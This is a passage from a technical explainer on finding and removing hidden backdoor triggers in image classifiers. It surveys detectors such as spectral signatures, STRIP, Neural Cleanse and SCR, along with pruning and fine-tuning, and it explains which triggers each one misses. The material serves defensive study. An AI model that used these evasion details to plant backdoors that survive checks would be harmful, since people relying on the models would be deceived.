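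Looking at every image is rarely practical. At three seconds per image, a million images would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Reviewing a random sample of 300 images takes 15 minutes, and the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image if the poisoning rate is 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. At either rate, the reviewer still has to notice the trigger. Sampling from one class at a time improves the odds when the attacker has concentrated the poisoned images in a single target class. A wrong label may also reveal a poisoned image even if nobody can see its trigger.

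## Which checks on the images find hidden triggers?

A program can check the training images before the model is put into use, or check each incoming image afterward. The check's detection rate is the share of poisoned images it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. If only a small share of the images is poisoned, most of the flagged images can be clean.

### Copies and odd pixels

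Some attackers poison a training set with altered copies of its images and leave the originals in place. In the experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues copied training images, brightened one pixel and added the copies with a false label. A program can find such copies by measuring the L2 distance between pairs of images. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels, two unrelated colour images of 32 by 32 pixels are about $60\sqrt{2 \times 3072}$, or 4,700, apart. A copy with one pixel changed by 150 in each channel is only about 260 from its original, and a copy with every value changed by 4 is about 222 away. Making the trigger fainter therefore makes the copy easier to find. Any two nearly identical images with different labels are worth inspecting, whatever the trigger.

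A search for duplicates finds nothing if the attacker replaces the originals or uses new photographs. A clean-label copy has the same label as its original, so it looks like an ordinary duplicate.

A pixel trigger in a fixed position also shifts that pixel's average value across the class. In the colour-photograph experiment by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 1,000 of the 6,000 images labelled "bird" had the same pixel raised, by as little as 38 levels. A defender could subtract the average of the neighbouring pixels from that pixel in each image, then average the results over the class. The trigger would add about 6 levels to this average. If the difference between a pixel and its neighbours normally has a standard deviation of 15 levels, chance would shift the average by only about $15/\sqrt{6000} = 0.2$ levels. This test should therefore expose the pixel, but it would miss the vision-transformer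 trigger of Deng and Zhou, because that trigger's position and colour vary.

### Blurring, compressing, cropping and flipping

A defender can also process every image to try to destroy any trigger without having to find it. The table shows what remains of four patterns after a mild blur that averages 2-by-2 blocks of pixels.

| Trigger | Change before blurring | Change after blurring |
|---|---|---|
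| One pixel | 150 levels | About 38 levels, over four pixels |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 10 levels | None |
| Independent random sign at each pixel | 4 levels | About 2 levels |
| Vertical bands repeating every 8 pixels | 20 levels | About 18 levels |

Blurring an image removes fine trigger patterns but leaves broad ones, such as wide bands. A blur strong enough to remove the bands would also remove much of the detail that the classifier needs.

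Shifting an image by one pixel swaps the light and dark squares of a checkerboard trigger, and mirroring it moves a corner pixel to the corner on the other side. These changes do less to disrupt the trigger if the victim trained the network on shifted and mirrored images. Mirroring also changes the meaning of some images, such as a "keep left" sign, though not others, such as a photo of a horse.

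JPEG compression changes pixel values, so it should destroy text hidden in their last bits. But Yang, Nguyen and colleagues used JPEG compression as a trigger, and a defender who compressed every incoming image would activate that backdoor. Compressing the whole training set before training is safer, because clean images then contain similar compression traces and the network is less likely to associate those traces with the target label.

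### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues search the network's features instead of the pixels. If an attacker labels marked planes "bird", the "bird" class contains two groups of images that the network recognises for different reasons. Their method, spectral signatures, looks for this split:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Take all the images with one label and record their features $R(x_i)$ in one of the network's later layers.
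3. Subtract the class average $\bar R$ from each image's features.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
5. Give each image the score $\left((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\right)^2$, which is high if the image lies far from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the highest-scoring images, repeat for every label and train a new network on the rest.

The main direction of variation tends to point towards the poison because the gap between the groups adds variance. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the groups' average features. The covariance of the whole class, which describes how its features vary together, is

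$$(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The last term adds variance only along the line between the two averages. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the gap must be about $8\sigma$. With 250 among 5,250, it must be about $11\sigma$, so a smaller amount of poison has to stand out more. The method can also succeed with smaller gaps, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

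The table shows the results for the two hand-picked pixel triggers on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Left after removal | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pixel on planes | 250 | 57 | 74.2% | 2.0% |
| Grey pixel on planes | 500 | 7 | 89.8% | 1.5% |
| Brown pixel on cars | 250 | 24 | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| Brown pixel on cars | 500 | 0 | 92.0% | 0.0% |

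These final success rates are close to those of an unpoisoned network. The poison that remained was too little to plant a working backdoor.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 500, it discards 7,500 images, of which at least 7,000 are clean, or 14% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy still stayed between 92.2% and 92.7%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data. Losing clean images could matter more in a dataset with small classes.

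The same calculation failed on raw pixels because ordinary differences between photographs hide the trigger. The network amplifies the trigger in its features because the trigger helps predict the label.

An attack can escape detection if the features of its poisoned images don't form a separate group. Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, in which the training images never contain the trigger. They specified which class was poisoned and used the method to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the 100 poisoned images. Flagging 135 images at random would have found about 15, so the poisoned images must have been nearer the class average than many clean images.

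### Clustering and a test with blur

Activation clustering sorts the same kind of features into groups. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a version that reduces each image's features to ten numbers and splits every class in two with the k-means algorithm. It flags the smaller group only if that group is at most 35% of the class. Without this limit, the method would flag part of every clean class, because k-means splits clean classes in two as well.

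Xiang and colleagues compared both methods with their own on single-pixel backdoors. Their method, cluster impurity, uses the data to set the number of groups in each class, then blurs the images in each group and counts how many change class. Blurring rarely changes the network's prediction for a clean image of a bird, but a plane classified as "bird" because of one pixel is often classified as a plane again. The table gives detection rates for 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

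| Change per colour channel | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Cluster impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 levels | 44.3% | 62.2% | 96.2% |
| 64 levels | 47.4% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| 102 levels | 61.6% | 84.7% | 98.5% |

Cluster impurity flagged at most 0.4% of clean images at any strength. After the flagged images were removed and the classifier was retrained, the attack almost never worked and clean accuracy did not fall.

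Activation clustering did worse, even though Xiang and colleagues specified which class was poisoned and which group to remove. Its overall false alarm rate was about 4%, but all the false alarms were in one class, so it discarded roughly 1,800 of the 5,000 real birds in the best cases and more than half of them in the worst.

The figures for spectral signatures are surprisingly poor. Xiang and colleagues set the method to flag half of all clean images, and flagging images at random at that rate would have caught 50% of the poisoned ones. They used one score threshold for all ten classes, which may partly explain the poor figures. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* points out that raw scores are not comparable between classes, and Tran and colleagues instead remove a fixed number of images from each class. The triggers also differed. Tran and colleagues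 gave the pixel a fixed colour, while Xiang and colleagues shifted its existing one. The comparison therefore shows that the result depends on the settings, but it doesn't overturn the earlier success.

Cluster impurity works only on triggers that blurring destroys, so it could miss broad bands or large blocks. Xiang and colleagues report results only for single-pixel triggers.

### Traces in the fine waves

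Photographs have little energy at high frequencies. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) used the discrete cosine transform and found that many triggers add energy at these frequencies, including some that people can hardly see.

Changing one pixel by 150 levels in one channel of a 32-by-32 image spreads the change over all 1,024 waves, at an average strength of about $150/\sqrt{1024} = 4.7$ each. This is negligible next to the strong broad waves but can stand out among the finest ones. Blending in another picture has a similar effect, because the edges of the two pictures don't line up, which makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

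Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on the transforms of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or faint blends. They used none of the attackers' triggers in training. The cartoon and the noise patterns in the table come from Chen and colleagues and from Li, Xue and colleagues.

| Trigger | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, German traffic signs |
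|---|---|---|
| Visible white square | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.3% | 99.4% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.99% | 100% |
| Noise in a few pixels | 100% | 99.9% |

The invisible noise was easier to detect than the visible square. On CIFAR-10, a similar detector that worked directly on the pixels found only 1.4% of the images with the square and 56.5% of those with the noise.

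Zeng and colleagues report overall accuracy on tests in which half the images contained triggers. Those figures imply false alarm rates of about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on the traffic signs. If only 1% of the traffic sign images contained triggers, about 92% of the flagged images would be clean.

The detector also needs clean images similar to those it will check. When it was trained on CIFAR-10 and used on the traffic signs, it flagged about 63% of clean signs. Adjusting it with 100 clean signs reduced that rate to about 17%, but detection of the blended cartoon fell to 45.7%.

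A trigger can work without fine waves. Zeng and colleagues computed a smooth trigger that succeeded 97.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 85.5% for the unpoisoned network. A detector trained on filtered versions of ordinary patterns did not learn to find this trigger. After training on the smooth trigger itself, the detector classified 82.5% of images correctly in a test on that trigger and found 89.4% of images with other smooth patterns that were not in its training data. A defender with suitable examples can therefore adapt the check to smooth triggers.

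### Blending incoming images with others

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests images as they arrive at a finished model. It blends each image with many clean ones and measures how much the model's predictions vary. If a clean handwritten 8 is blended separately with a 5, a 3 and a 0, the predictions usually differ. If the 8 contains a trigger for "7", the model may classify every blend as a 7.

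The measure of variation is entropy. For one blended image with class probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_M$, it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i.$$

The entropy is 0 when the model gives one class all the probability, and 2 when it splits the probability evenly between four classes. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the image if the average falls below a threshold. The defender sets this threshold using only clean images, for example so that 1% of them cause a false alarm.

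At that setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a small square trigger and none of the triggered images in the CIFAR-10 and German traffic sign tests. With ten blends per image, the check took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the original classification.

STRIP detected some faint triggers. When Gao and colleagues made a patch 90% transparent on CIFAR-10, STRIP missed only 0.1% of the images carrying it, at a 0.5% false alarm rate. It also caught every image with a cartoon blended in at a ratio of 0.3. However, blending at that ratio can change a pixel value by 76 levels, far more than the weakest watermark triggers do.

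Later tests were less favourable to STRIP. *NCCR* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 its detection score was 0.99 for a patch, where 1 is perfect, but 0.74 for a blended picture and 0.65 for a wave of bands. In the same tests, activation clustering scored about 0.99 on all three triggers. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that STRIP had an AUROC of 0.989 for a patch but did no better than guessing on WaNet's warp (0.475) and the hidden message of Li, Li and colleagues (0.498).

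STRIP works only if the trigger survives blending. An even blend halves the strength of a faint watermark and adds another picture on top. It also mixes a warped picture's edges with normal ones, which hides the warp. The hidden message is specific to its picture and, on ImageNet, usually fails on a different one. *MISA* (2021) shows examples in which a backdoored network no longer recognised the trigger after blending. The entropies of clean and triggered images then overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

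STRIP can also miss backdoors that work only on images from certain classes, because blending in an image from another class can stop the backdoor from working. Gao and colleagues excluded such attacks from their main claim.

### Scaling the pixel values

SCALE-UP, the method of Guo and colleagues, needs only the model's final answers, whereas STRIP needs its probabilities. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above the maximum, and counts how often the answer stays the same:

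$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{\text{number of scaled copies with the same answer as } x}{\text{number of scaled copies}}.$$

Scaled prediction consistency is the fraction of an image's brightened copies that keep the original prediction, so it is 0.8 if four of five copies do. Clean images wash out as they get brighter, so the classifier's predictions for them tend to change. A strong trigger can keep producing the target label, which gives a high score.

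Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, found that this test could not separate clean images from images with a blended trigger. Suppose a trigger raises a pixel's value from 51 to 56. Multiplying both values by 3 gives 153 and 168, so the difference grows from 5 to 15. Multiplying by 5 gives 255 and 280, but 280 is capped at 255, so the difference disappears. At a factor of 11, every pixel value above 23 reaches that cap. Clean images also cause errors, because a dark object can keep its shape as the image brightens, and the classifier can then give the same answer every time.

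Pal and colleagues' version first subtracts a small amount from every pixel value, so that fewer pixels reach the maximum when the values are scaled up. It then applies a mask that keeps only the part of the image where the trigger has its effect. The defender doesn't know where that part is, so the method searches for the mask and the poisoned images together. It looks for a mask that keeps the classifier's predictions on suspected images stable under scaling, and uses that stability to update the set of suspected images.

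This version checks training sets without needing extra clean images or a manually set threshold. Pal and colleagues report an average AUROC about 4% to 36% higher than earlier methods. The approach still assumes that the backdoor's response survives scaling after the adjustment.

### How detectors perform in recent comparisons

In *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested only on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. Abad and colleagues then tested a selection of defences using default settings.

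On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after spectral signatures was 41.4% with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 95.3% with 20% poisoned. After SCALE-UP, the rates were 48.6% and 84.3%. Spectral signatures probably did worse at 20% because the clean images in the target class became the outliers. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so an attack with wrong labels at that poisoning rate puts about 10,000 poisoned images into a class with at most 500 clean ones. Activation clustering would fail for the same reason, but anyone who counted the labels would notice the oversized class.

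Results on one dataset did not reliably predict results on another. Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, reduced attack success to at most about 1% on ImageNet with 1,000 classes, while clean accuracy stayed between 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, it left clean accuracy at only about 12%. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have improved several of these results.

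Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, compared nine detectors on up to twelve attacks that used only poisoned data. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for four of them. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and in this test it was given the target class and the number of poisoned images. Beatrix looks for unusual combinations of features. Confusion training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images, which make ordinary images hard to learn but leave the backdoor intact.

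| Trigger | SPECTRE | Beatrix | Confusion training | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 94.8% | 62.4% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Blended picture | 99.8% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Reduced colours | 98.0% | 98.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Waves in the colour channels | 95.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden message | 80.4% | 87.9% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Warp | 53.6% | 58.4% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

An invisible trigger was often no harder to detect than a visible patch. But on all three datasets, each of the eight older detectors missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images from at least one attack. SPECTRE, for example, found 99.8% of the blended images on CIFAR-10 but only 20.2% on CIFAR-100.

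SCR, the new method, starts with 30 trusted clean images per class. It approximates the features $h_i$ of each suspect image with a weighted average of the trusted images' features $h_j^r$, and keeps what is left over:

$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j^r, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1.$$

The average accounts for normal variation, such as a bird's pose or background. The method then looks for a class in which many leftovers point in the same direction, and flags the images that lie far along that direction. It can find the hidden message even though the pixel changes differ from image to image, because the network responds to them in a similar way. When Yang and colleagues scored images by the size of the leftover alone, average detection fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100.

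On average, SCR detected more than 99.7% of the poisoned images in each dataset, with false alarm rates of 0.2% to 2.0%. After retraining without the flagged images, attack success averaged less than 1%, and overall clean accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean data. The loss in accuracy was mainly in the target class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for that class was 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images.

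The method needs 3,000 trusted images for CIFAR-100, equal to 6% of the training set's size. It also assumes a single target class, because it looks for one class that stands out from the others. Without this search, false alarms rose to between 47% and 63%. Attacks that target every class at once, such as those of Yin and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues, violate the single-target assumption, and Yang and colleagues leave them to future work.

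### Can a program tell a trigger from an ordinary feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. The hat is a trigger, but cats in hats could also appear in a clean dataset. If a clean dataset and a poisoned one contain the same images and labels, a detector that uses only those images and labels must give the same result for both, and one of the results will be wrong.

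Some triggers work on classifiers that no one has tampered with. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Earlier researchers found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where antlers make a classifier more likely to label pictures of other things "deer".

Every detector in this section relies on an assumption that an attack can violate. Spectral signatures and clustering depend on poisoned images having different features from clean ones, so they can miss attacks like Saha and colleagues', where the features are similar. The frequency test depends on unusual high-frequency patterns, which smooth triggers lack. STRIP depends on the trigger still working after the image is blended with others.

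Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on images with a certain feature when $k$ other training images contain it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such image:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

To illustrate a measure of feature strength, researchers put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed those images' labels and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses a cheaper approximation that requires less computation. It assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, which ties detection to the attack's success. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a detector would have no basis for singling out the weaker trigger.

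A strong feature can be legitimate. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding one picture of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed. A detector that removes the images with the strongest feature might therefore discard the rare examples that the model needs, especially if nobody has poisoned the dataset.

The argument applies to programs that see only images and labels. A defender who also knows where each image came from can find further evidence of an attack, such as all the cats in hats coming from one unknown contributor.

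## Which checks on the trained model find or remove the backdoor?

A company that downloads a finished classifier may never see its training images, but it can still test the model, inspect its internals and retrain it. The most common test, measuring accuracy on clean held-out images, gives almost no information about whether the model has a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one of 10,000 test photographs, a backdoor that always works can lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

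In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) trained networks on data in which triggered images made up 10% of the target class. One network, NasNet, classified 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly whether the trigger was a black square or a faint pattern over the whole image. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with the square but only 6% with the pattern, so clean accuracy alone did not show which model was dangerous.

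Testing the model on held-out images from the poisoned dataset doesn't reveal the backdoor. Some of those images contain the trigger, but they also carry the attacker's label, so the backdoor's wrong answers count as correct. In the experiments by Truong and colleagues, accuracy on held-out poisoned data was within three percentage points of accuracy on held-out clean data.

### Searching for a shortcut to each class

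Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, look for the trigger itself. In a backdoored model, one small change sends images of every kind to the target class. Sending them all to any other class should take a much larger change. The method compares these changes in four steps:

1. Pick a class $t$ and collect some clean images.
2. Search for one pattern $\Delta$ and one mask $m$ that together send nearly all the images to class $t$, while keeping the mask small.
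3. Record the size of the mask and repeat the search for every other class.
4. Flag any class whose mask is unusually small.

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original:

$$x'_i = (1-m_i)\,x_i + m_i\Delta_i.$$

The search minimises

$$\sum_x \mathcal{L}(f(x'),t) + \lambda\sum_i m_i,$$

where the first term is low if the model $f$ assigns the altered images to class $t$, and the second is the size of the mask. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class $t$.

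To decide what counts as unusually small, the method uses medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect. If $s_t$ is the mask size for class $t$, and MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their median, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_t-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}.$$

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2. Suppose a model has five classes with mask sizes of 12, 55, 60, 62 and 70. The median is 60 and the median absolute deviation is 5, so the first class has an index of 48 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 6.5, and Neural Cleanse flags it.

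Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. In four of the backdoored models, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two had triggers covering 7%, one of which was called a "watermark" but was visible text and a symbol. The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. In four of the six, the method flagged only the true target class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 that were not the target.

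That model took 5.2 hours to check, at 14.6 seconds per class. Stopping most of the searches early and finishing only the promising ones reduced the time to 1.3 hours.

### Small patches and faint patterns

Neural Cleanse suits small patches because the real trigger sets an upper limit on the mask size for the target class. A 4 by 4 square, for example, limits the mask to 16 pixels. As the square grows, the mask becomes harder to distinguish from those of untargeted classes. On 32 by 32 images of traffic signs, Neural Cleanse failed to detect the backdoor when the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image.

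A trigger that replaces one pixel has a mask size of only 1, so it should stand out even more. But the search still has to find that pixel, and none of the six models had a trigger smaller than 4 by 4 pixels.

A faint watermark covers every pixel, but its mask values are low. Blending a picture into a 32-by-32 image at a ratio of 0.2 gives a mask size of $0.2\times1024$, or about 205. That is slightly more than the 196 of a 14-by-14 square, so the blend might escape detection. At a ratio of 0.02, the mask size is about 20, close to that of the small square. These sizes are upper limits, because the search may find a smaller change that works. They suggest that a faint trigger can be easier to detect this way than a stronger one of the same area.

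Li, Xue and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on the invisible triggers described earlier, using German traffic signs. The table lists the classes Neural Cleanse flagged in two tests and the highest anomaly index in a third, where every class was a target with its own trigger.

| Trigger | Flagged when all classes lead to class 28 | Flagged when only class 4 leads to class 7 | Highest index when every class is a target |
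|---|---|---|---|
| Visible 4 by 4 square | 2, 12, 28 | – | – |
| Noise with an L2 penalty | 28 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.80 |
| Noise in a few pixels | 0, 28 | 0, 1 | 1.22 |
| Noise with an L-infinity penalty | 11, 28 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.57 |
| Text in the last bits | – | 0, 1, 2 | 1.37 |

Neural Cleanse found the correct target for every trigger that worked on all classes, and it raised no false alarm for the noise with an L2 penalty. The paper's claim that invisible triggers defeat the method therefore holds only for the other two tests, and the triggers' faintness was probably not the main reason the method failed there. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger works on images from all classes and that most classes are not targets. Visible triggers can violate these assumptions too. In the original Neural Cleanse study, detection became very difficult when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes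 had their own visible trigger.

To look for a backdoor that affects only one source class, a defender can search every pair of source and target classes separately. For 43 classes, this means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

Faintness made the trigger harder to recover. The patterns rebuilt for the hidden text and for the noise spread over the image looked very different from the real triggers. For the white square, the search produced a similar shape in the same place.

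Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches for a mask and a pattern assume the pattern is static, so they miss triggers such as a change of image style. These searches could also miss a warp, whose pixel changes depend on the picture.

### Probing the model pixel by pixel

*One-Pixel Signature* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor detector whose name makes it easy to confuse with the one-pixel attack. Both change one pixel and read the model's probabilities, but the detector does this on a blank image to examine the model, while the attack looks for a change that makes the model misclassify a particular photograph.

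Starting from a black image $I_0$, the detector sets one pixel to each possible value in turn and records the highest probability that each class receives. For class $k$ and the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the result is

$$S_k(i,j)=\max_v\; p(k\mid I_0\text{ with pixel }(i,j)\text{ set to }v).$$

Repeating this for every pixel gives one map per class. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image with 256 possible values per pixel, this takes about 200,000 queries but doesn't require access to the model's weights. A backdoored model's maps tend to have sharper peaks. In models trained on ten ImageNet classes, the highest value in the average map was 0.90 for backdoored models and 0.07 for clean ones.

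A second network then learns to recognise such maps. For most of the tests, Huang and colleagues trained it on 300 clean models and 300 backdoored models whose triggers were random patches. They then tested it on 300 other clean models and 300 backdoored models whose triggers were small pictures of clothing, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Data | One-pixel signature | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
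| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 60.5% |
| Pictures of clothing | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| German traffic signs | 88.5% | 60.7% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 88.7% | 54.4% |

Neural Cleanse did much worse here than in its original tests. One likely reason is that each backdoored model could have several triggers at varying positions, while Neural Cleanse looks for one fixed pattern. The comparison also favours the signature detector because it was trained on hundreds of examples of similar attacks. When the tested models had a different design from those used to train the detector, the detector's accuracy on handwritten digits fell to between 76.5% and 85.2%.

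Training hundreds of models takes a lot of compute, but the detector can work with far fewer. For handwritten digits, 25 clean and 25 backdoored models were enough for about 95% accuracy.

The experiments did not include single-pixel backdoors, despite the name. The detector should work well on a bright pixel in a fixed position, since it tries that pixel directly. It might miss a brown pixel, because it sets all three colour channels to the same value and therefore tests only shades of grey. A faint watermark would be even harder to detect, because no single pixel carries much of the signal.

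### Rebuilding a trigger from one photograph

Neural Cleanse needs a set of clean images. With only one, it can easily find a change that fools the model on that image and no other. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, describe SmoothInv, which gets around this by averaging the model's probabilities $F$ over 40 noisy copies of the image:

$$G(x)=\frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}F(x+\delta_i),$$

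where each $\delta_i$ is random noise. Many small adversarial changes stop working when noise covers them, while a strong trigger can survive. SmoothInv then searches for a change $p$ that raises the averaged probability of a suspected class $t$:

$$\min_p\; -\ln G_t(x+p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

Finally, the defender adds the same change to other clean images. If the model then classifies most of them as $t$, that class is probably the backdoor's target.

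Sun and Kolter tried this on ImageNet models with single-pixel and nine-pixel triggers, planted through altered training code. The table shows how often changes computed from one photograph worked on other images when the researchers already knew the target class.

| Method | Single-pixel backdoor | Nine-pixel backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's real trigger | 79.7% | 99.3% |
| Neural Cleanse, one image | 0% | 0% |
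| Same search without noise | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| SmoothInv | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The rebuilt trigger was more effective than the attacker's pixel, partly because it was allowed to be larger. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the real trigger had an average L2 size of 1.04, while the rebuilt one could be as large as 5 or 10. SmoothInv altered a group of pixels in the correct corner of the image, so it found the backdoor without recovering the exact pixel. The noise made less difference for the single pixel than for a larger patch in another model, where it raised the success rate from 36% to 88%.

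In separate tests, SmoothInv identified the correct target class in all four backdoored models. Sun and Kolter left its use as a general detector to future work, so they reported no false alarm rate for clean models. They also studied only patch and pixel triggers.

An attacker can try to make a trigger that fails when noise is added. When Sun and Kolter trained the single-pixel model this way, the attacker's success rate fell from 79.7% to 45.8%. The nine-pixel trigger still worked 92.6% of the time, but SmoothInv could rebuild a version of it that worked 88.8% of the time.

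### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning removes a backdoor by switching off the units that respond to the trigger. Fine-tuning trains the model further on trusted images, in the hope that the weights will change enough to break the link between trigger and label. Fine-pruning combines the two methods.

Wang and colleagues used the rebuilt trigger to decide which units to prune. In the traffic-sign model, the most responsive 1% of units in one layer were enough to activate the backdoor, but many other units could also activate it. Removing the backdoor therefore required pruning about 30% of the layer's units, which reduced clean accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. Pruning an earlier layer instead brought attack success below 1% in all four models with a white-square trigger, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 percentage points.

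How well pruning removes a backdoor depends on how closely the rebuilt trigger matches the real one. In a face-recognition model with a larger trigger, pruning 30% of the units reduced the rebuilt trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the rebuilt trigger would have thought the model was nearly safe. The same could happen with the faint patterns that Neural Cleanse rebuilt poorly in tests by Li, Xue and colleagues.

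Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model for one pass, in most cases on a tenth of the original training data. In one version, they added the rebuilt trigger to 20% of these images and kept the correct labels, so that the model would learn to ignore the trigger. The table gives the success rate of the attacker's trigger.

| Model and trigger | Before | After clean images only | After adding the rebuilt trigger |
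|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, white square | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs, white square | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| Faces of 1,283 people, white square | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| Faces of 65 people, white square | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Faces of 2,622 people, larger square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Faces of 2,622 people, text and symbol | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining on clean images alone barely affected the first four backdoors but worked much better against the last two. In those two, the attacker had tied the trigger to a few selected units in a finished model, and Wang and colleagues suggest that resetting those units was enough to disable it.

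Truong and colleagues were more hopeful, concluding that a few training passes over clean data can make a backdoor ineffective. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for two triggers, a black square and a faint wave over the whole image.

| Network | Square, before | Square, after | Wave, before | Wave, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74% | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| NasNet | 74% | 9% | 63% | 8% |
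| NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 5% | 79% | 8% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same or rose slightly. NasNet kept more of the backdoor on a set of flower photographs, where the square still had an 18% success rate after fine-tuning. Patterns over the whole image could also survive if the attacker blended them in strongly enough, but this made them easier to see.

Several differences could explain why clean images worked so much better here than in the earlier study. Truong and colleagues trained for more than one pass and set aside 19% of the data as clean. They also poisoned only about 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, compared with 10% to 20% of the data for the white-square models. Their backdoors were weaker to begin with, so the results don't show that a few passes will remove a backdoor that works nearly every time.

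### What larger comparisons found

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, ran 11,492 combinations of attack and defence on four datasets and four network designs. One of their scores is the defence effectiveness rate, which rewards a fall in attack success and penalises a loss of clean accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}})+1}{2}.$$

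Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack success rate and $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that changes neither rate scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 98% to 8% and lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.935.

Most defences scored well against a visible BadNets patch but much worse against a blended picture. The blended attack dates from 2017, yet its backdoor remained hard to remove on all four datasets. Most defences also scored considerably lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on the three datasets with fewer classes.

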